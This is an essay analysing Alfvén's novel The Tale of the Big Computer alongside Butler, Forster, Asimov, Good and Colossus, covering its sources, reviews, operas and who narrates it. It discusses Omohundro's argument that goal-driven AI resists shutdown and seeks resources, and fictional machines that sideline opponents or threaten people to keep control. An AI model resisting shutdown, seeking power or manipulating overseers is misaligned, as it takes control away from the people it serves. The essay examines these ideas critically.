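The narrator considers computers morally superior because they have no lust for power, and traces this to their origins. The human brain evolved as a weapon, and cunning made people masters of nature. When people later had to put society's interests before their own, they still had brains made for fighting, and most of those who gained power used it to get more. Computers started out as problem-solvers that needed only electricity and maintenance. They could always be certain of both, so they never needed power or came to want it.

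After the Great Disaster the computers went without current or maintenance for so long that parts of them rusted, and people broke up many machines for components. The people who rebuilt the computers learned from this and made sure that nobody could cut off the current again. The narrator also admits that nobody is quite sure which circuits in the brain produce the lust for power, so it's hard to see how anyone could have checked that the computers lack them.

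The appeal to origins still has some merit. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard also contrasts the competitive motives that people evolved with the motives of machines, which people can design. Hibbard therefore wants a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives, whereas the narrator seems to think that machines have harmless motives by default.

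Designing them may be difficult. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system that plans ahead to reach a goal will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gets more resources. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It can't play when it's off, so unless its designers prevent it, it has a reason to resist being turned off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, to improve its game. This would be true even if the robot didn't enjoy power and hadn't evolved among rivals, because power is useful for almost any goal.

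This argument applies to systems that pursue a goal over time and can choose among many ways of reaching it. A computer that works out a tax table and then stops gains nothing from staying on. The narrator describes a sort of safeguard, which is to leave "psychocyclic circuits" out of machines that run important organisational matters. These circuits, copied from the brain, allow a computer to start work without a program. They are useful for writing poetry but make the machines unreliable. Yet by the end of the story many supercomputers spend most of their time considering the future of mankind, and the narrator doesn't explain who gave them this task.

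The narrator also says that a revolt would be hopeless because the computers control all production, which "would automatically stop". The rebels would be left without food or heat, as their ancestors were in the Great Disaster. A computer whose only goal was a stable society would have good reason to keep this arrangement, even if it had no desire for power.

### Whether to keep people

The supercomputers haven't announced what they will do about people. Their decision may take a long time or only a few microseconds, and until then the narrator guesses at their reasons. The narrator expects them to reduce the number of people but not to abolish them, because computers have a strong sense of tradition. People kept a fraction of their horses after the internal-combustion engine made them unnecessary, and the narrator thinks computers will surely be at least as considerate. The comparison is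 less comforting given that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million at the end of the First World War to about 3 million in 1960.

People might also be worth keeping as insurance. After the Great Disaster the computers were helpless, and people rebuilt civilisation from what they could find in museums and rubbish dumps. But the narrator also sees people as a possible security risk, though a small one, since they think too slowly to do more than local damage and are deeply grateful to the computers. The narrator doesn't notice that these considerations conflict. People would be good insurance only if they could feed themselves and repair machines without the network, which would also make them better able to revolt.

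The remaining issue is the cost of keeping people. Huge factories run solely to supply them with food and luxuries, and computers could easily do any work they do in return. This society is the richest in history, but the narrator says that wealth is no excuse for waste and asks whether society "can afford mankind". People had earlier applied the same accounting to one another when they abolished the clerks, the doctors and the teachers. The narrator leaves people's wishes out of the calculation and mentions their feelings only because gratitude makes them less likely to revolt.

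### Butler, Forster, Good, Asimov and Jones

The idea that machines might replace people was already a century old. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He expanded it two years later and reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate underground rooms where a single Machine supplies everything.

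Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is about four Machines that plan the world economy. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which is about real research, the British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in 1966 like Alfvén's, is about a computer in charge of America's nuclear weapons.

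| Work | How the machines gain control | Whether they want it | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Among the Machines* | People go on improving and tending them | No, they are free of ambition | They live like well-kept horses and dogs, unless they destroy the machines first |
| *Erewhon* | In the same way, according to a treatise that alarms the country | The treatise speaks of machines that serve in order to rule | They destroy the machines after a civil war said to have killed half of them |
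| *The Machine Stops* | People leave everything to the Machine and forget how it works | It shows no wish for control, though one rebel thinks it has a goal of its own | They die when it fails, except for outcasts on the surface |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | People follow their economic advice, and the Machines quietly move opponents out of important jobs | Only in order to protect humanity | They live in peace but no longer decide their future |
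| Good | People build one very intelligent machine, which designs better ones | That depends on the aims people give them | They may prosper if the machines stay under control |
| *Colossus* | It links up with its Soviet counterpart and threatens people with missiles | Yes, as the way to prevent war | They obey it |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* | People hand over one task after another, then remove themselves | No, according to the narrator | The computers are still deciding |

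Butler is the closest to Alfvén. His letter has the evolutionary joke, the comparison with horses and the machines without ambition. The treatise in *Erewhon* also suggests that advanced machines will each have many parents, as Alfvén's do, and that people may become parasites on them. But Butler's letter argues that the machines would treat people kindly because they would always need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, though he thought that day very remote. Alfvén's survivors bring it about on purpose, which removes the reason for the kindness. The two writers also use satire in opposite ways, since Butler's letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, while Alfvén's narrator sees nothing to object to.

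Forster's story shows how the survivors' plan for automatic maintenance could fail. The Machine has a Mending Apparatus, and when the music goes wrong, its committee promises a repair that never comes. People complain about the music, the mouldy fruit and the stinking bathwater, and then get used to them. When the beds stop arriving as well, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. By then nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Kuno, a rebel in the story, says that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. People are in that position at the end of Alfvén's book. As Kuno and his mother are dying, she predicts that some fool will start the Machine again, and he replies that humanity has learnt its lesson. In Alfvén's book people do restart the computers, having learnt only that they should not interfere with them.

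Asimov's Machines illustrate Omohundro's argument 58 years before he made it. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they calculate that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect their position by gently arranging for their opponents to lose influence. Colossus reasons similarly from its order to prevent war, but it can use missiles to protect its position. Neither the Machines nor Colossus needs the lust for power that Alfvén's narrator looks for in the computers' wiring.

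Good expected progress to come from machines improving their own design, whereas the decisive step in Alfvén's book is that they can reproduce without help. Good also thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. It would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Vernor Vinge quotes him in *Technological Singularity*. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of AI, omits this condition from the passage. Good had been blunter in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he said that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Alfvén's survivors take great care over who may touch the computers,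 but the narrator never mentions anyone deciding what the computers are for.

None of this shows that Alfvén borrowed from these writers. Anyone who knew both Darwin and computers could have made the evolutionary joke, and *Colossus* appeared too close to his own book to be a likely source. There is, however, evidence that Butler influenced Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control. In the original, Turing's sentence goes on to mention Butler's *Erewhon*.

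## Translations, reviews and whether the book is a warning

The book first appeared in English in 1968, in a translation by Naomi Walford. Victor Gollancz of London called it *The Great Computer: A Vision*. Coward-McCann of New York called it *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision*, which is closer to the Swedish title, where *saga* means a fairy tale. In 1969 Award Books published an American paperback as *The End of Man?*, with a back cover that misdescribed the plot. Award promised a "nightmare battle" between the surviving humans and the Big Computer, and hinted that the computers might have plotted the breakdown. In the book nobody fights the computers, and none of the theories about the Great Disaster involves a plot by machines.

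A German edition followed in 1970. A 1986 edition carried Alfvén's own name, according to *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022), a news article from KTH, his old university. The American computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz included an excerpt in *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction*, an anthology that Addison-Wesley published in 1977.

### The reviews

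The artist Anna Lundh, in an essay for Triple Canopy, calls the book an instant success in Sweden. Gollancz told British readers on the jacket that Alfvén had "lost his anonymity completely". Harvey Gardner still did not know that Olof Johannesson was Alfvén when he reviewed the book for *The New York Times* in early 1968, and Werner Wiskari, who had reported on Sweden for the paper, wrote a letter of correction. Judith Merril, a science-fiction writer and editor, reviewed the book in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* that June.

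One critic quoted in Triple Canopy found the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation". Schlock Value's later blog review, *The End of Man?*, also calls the book dry. The blogger was thankful that it's short, but enjoyed reading a novel that has no characters or conflict and reads more like a scientific paper. The blogger laughed most at the automatic voter and thought Alfvén eerily right about working from home, internet shopping and smartphones.

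The same reviewer was baffled by "Computer Jesus". In the book, the first computer starts work in a small laboratory that some people believe was a converted stable. Its signal lights flash like stars, and the narrator calls the engineers present "wise men". The calendar is meant to begin at the microsecond the computer started, with B.C. for Before Computer and A.D. for After Data. Because of a faulty clock, the computer turns out to have started six microseconds B.C., much as historians now put the birth of Jesus a few years before the year 1. A rival laboratory claimed to have been six months earlier, but its researchers admitted that their machine was not a computer, and the machine received the title of "predecessor". In the Gospel of Luke, John the Baptist is about six months older than Jesus, and in the Gospel of John he denies being the Messiah.

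The blogger thought this joke went nowhere. I doubt Alfvén worked it out so carefully without a purpose, and it affects how the rest of the book reads.

 It makes the narrator a believer, writing sacred history for people who dislike hearing the computer called an ordinary invention.

### Two operas

The Swedish composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl was in hospital after a heart attack when the book came out. He had already had one success with science fiction, the opera *Aniara* (1959), about a spaceship drifting off course. Soon after going home, he wrote to Alfvén that the book had "ignited" him. Alfvén doubted that the future would work on a stage, but he agreed to an opera on condition that he and his daughter Inger write the libretto. The Royal Opera in Stockholm commissioned the piece for the 1969–70 season, and its director announced that the Metropolitan Opera in New York had also invited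 it.

In September 1967 Blomdahl and Alfvén held a press conference at KTH's department of plasma physics, although there was no music to present. Blomdahl said he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer". He planned to make more than half of the music from electronic and recorded sounds, including his own heartbeat and those of other cardiac patients. Cosmic radiation would help control the tape recorders, so every performance would be different. His list of sounds included a sword striking a shield, a falling guillotine, a dishwasher and an atomic bomb, which would gradually drown out the orchestra. There would be no arias, and the only soloist would be a synthetic voice from KTH's speech laboratory.

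Blomdahl spent the following months on preparation because the electronic studio he needed was still under construction. He died of another heart attack on Friday, 14 June 1968, the day he rang Alfvén to say that he was ready to compose. Triple Canopy gives the date as Friday, 14 July, but 14 July was a Sunday.

KTH and the Vadstena Academy, a Swedish opera company, later took up the idea and planned a new opera for December 2020, fifty years after Alfvén's Nobel Prize. The pandemic delayed it, and in 2022 KTH announced seventeen performances from 1 December. The stage was the hall of a disused nuclear reactor under the campus. Alfvén had been a member of the Atomic Energy Board before he turned against reactors. Åsa and Carl Unander-Scharin wrote the work for four singers, five instrumentalists, a dancer and a recorded voice from the future. They also rebuilt an old cinema organ so that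 a performer wearing rings on the fingers could play it in the air.

The two productions began in opposite moods. Blomdahl looked forward to being replaced, at least in front of reporters, whereas Carl Unander-Scharin said the new opera is about where people could be heading "if we don't think this through".

### Brunnstein, Dyson and Silicon Valley

The reader with the most political influence was probably Klaus Brunnstein, a German computer scientist and politician. In 1973 he used the book to open a public discussion about the future role of computers, and he later strongly influenced German law on privacy and computer security. It is unclear how much, if at all, Alfvén's book affected his work on those laws.

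The American historian George Dyson named a chapter of *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), his history of early computing, after Alfvén's book. Dyson thinks it is no coincidence that computers and nuclear weapons appeared together, and writes that only the collective intelligence of computers could save people from the weapons that computers had allowed them to invent. Alfvén's narrator likewise contrasts the first computer with a mushroom cloud and presents the computer as the force that would bring order out of chaos. Dyson also describes how early computers calculated whether bomb designs would explode, which the narrator leaves out.

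Leif Handberg, who managed the reactor-hall opera, says in KTH's article that the book has become a cult classic in Silicon Valley. He names no reader there, and he had an opera to promote. The article also places Alfvén at Berkeley, but his Californian post was in San Diego. The Computer History Museum in Silicon Valley owns a copy of *The End of Man?*, but it came with a collection of science fiction that Mowshowitz, a New York academic, donated.

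The evidence of admirers is better elsewhere. Billy Klüver, an engineer at Bell Labs in New Jersey who worked with artists such as Robert Rauschenberg, loved the book, according to his widow Julie Martin. He was not a neutral reader, since Alfvén had supervised his thesis, an animated film about moving electrons, and had sent him an inscribed copy of the book. One commenter on Schlock Value's review had found the novel through Dyson. This is evidence of a few enthusiasts, some of them in computing, but it gives no reason to think the book had a cult following.

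### Who is telling the story?

According to Triple Canopy, the ending makes it obvious that the narrator is a computer. Some of the novel's wording supports this. The narrator writes that "we" have had a horrific experience of men's incompetence, asks whether "our society" can afford mankind, as if mankind were not part of it, and nearly always calls people "they". The narrator also can't work out why anybody built cities, or how parked cars differed from cars in a queue.

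The strongest evidence that the narrator is a machine comes from the draft libretto Alfvén wrote with his daughter. It gave one column to the narrator, "Olof Johannesson", whose part was for the synthetic voice. They wanted it to sound "futuristic", "unreal" and "unengaged". So within about two years of publication Alfvén was content for his narrator to be a machine. Still, the composer, Blomdahl, wanted electronic sound wherever possible, and the choice of voice for an opera doesn't establish what Alfvén had in mind when he wrote the novel.

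Other passages suggest that the narrator is a person. The narrator says that "all of us when touring" have seen the ruined cities and must have tried to imagine living in one of their little cells. The narrator also calls computers "they" and wonders how long they will be willing to support men. The narrator has no idea what the supercomputers will decide or when, and defers to "the highest and best-informed authorities". The name also suggests a person, because computers in the story have hundreds of parents and "son of Johannes" would be an odd name for one.

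The narrator's ignorance doesn't prove that the narrator is human, because only the supercomputers are studying the question and an ordinary computer might not know their plans. The style doesn't help either, because the narrator mentions that it had become difficult to tell whether a person or a computer had written a historical thesis. A computer with many psychocyclic circuits would be a good candidate for the narrator, since people think these unreliable machines produce the most profound works.

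Judging by the text alone, the narrator seems slightly more likely to be a person than a computer, mainly because of the touring. But the remark about historical theses has little purpose in the story unless Alfvén wanted readers to wonder about this one. The narrator's identity changes the tone of the last line, "We shall all live happily ever after." If a computer is speaking, the line is an assurance from the side that will make the decision. A human narrator would be saying it while waiting for that decision, which could come within microseconds, and would be the book's best example of someone who has stopped thinking.

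### Evolution, bureaucrats or a warning

Triple Canopy holds that Alfvén takes no clear position for or against technology and treats it as a natural result of evolution. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also sees an argument about evolution, though a chilling one, in which humanity is an intermediate step towards machines. Much in the book supports this. The narrator compares nerves with wires and, when the network fails, notes that the disaster liberated nature, since people had been "more devastating than locusts". Lakes clear, and the stars become visible once the electric lights have gone. From this perspective, the end of human rule is one more change of species. A writer whom Triple Canopy quotes goes further and asks whether people shouldn't pass on the gift of consciousness to those better suited to it.

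Alfvén sounded rather like this in public. At the 1967 press conference, he and Blomdahl talked unsentimentally about computers relieving people of chores and eventually of thinking. But the narrator says almost the same thing in the first chapter, so Alfvén may have been staying in character to publicise the opera. In *Some Remarks on the Impact of Computers on Mathematics and Physics*, Meyer-Spasche (2019) says Alfvén was convinced that computers would deeply affect all of society, but her source is the novel. She also points out that in his Nobel lecture he discussed how new instruments change science but never mentioned computers.

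The evolutionary reading has a problem because the narrator gives evolution a purpose, and biological evolution has none. The narrator treats amoebas as a first step towards computers and says man's true greatness was to perceive this. The narrator even admits that a strict history would contain less bias and less "teleological argument", meaning argument from a supposed goal. People have often told the story of evolution as if it led up to themselves, and Alfvén makes that habit look silly by making computers the goal instead.

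The book is easier to defend as a satire of bureaucrats, because most of its jokes are about them. The narrator says that by the dawn of the computer age only gangsters, politicians and soldiers still clubbed their fellow men to death, though they now did it far more effectively. The narrator also says that administrators and sociologists refused to take Parkinson's Law seriously because Parkinson had put it wittily and intelligently, "and this always riles people", and because he had unmasked the officials. Alfvén may be defending his own method here. Schlock Value also comes close to reading the book as a satire of bureaucrats when it argues that the real target is what people do with computers. But the officials disappear with the Great Disaster, and if they were the whole problem, things should improve in the several chapters that follow.

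The case for reading the book as a warning rests on those later chapters. Most of humanity has died because people gave up the skills that would have kept them alive, and the survivors respond by giving up more. Each time the narrator announces that freedom is complete, someone has just lost some of theirs. But Alfvén makes no demand in the novel like his later one for a moratorium on reactors, and nothing in the book suggests that he wanted people to give up computers.

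The warning is more convincing if it includes the joke, because the supercomputers are only asking everybody the question that the officials once asked clerks and doctors.
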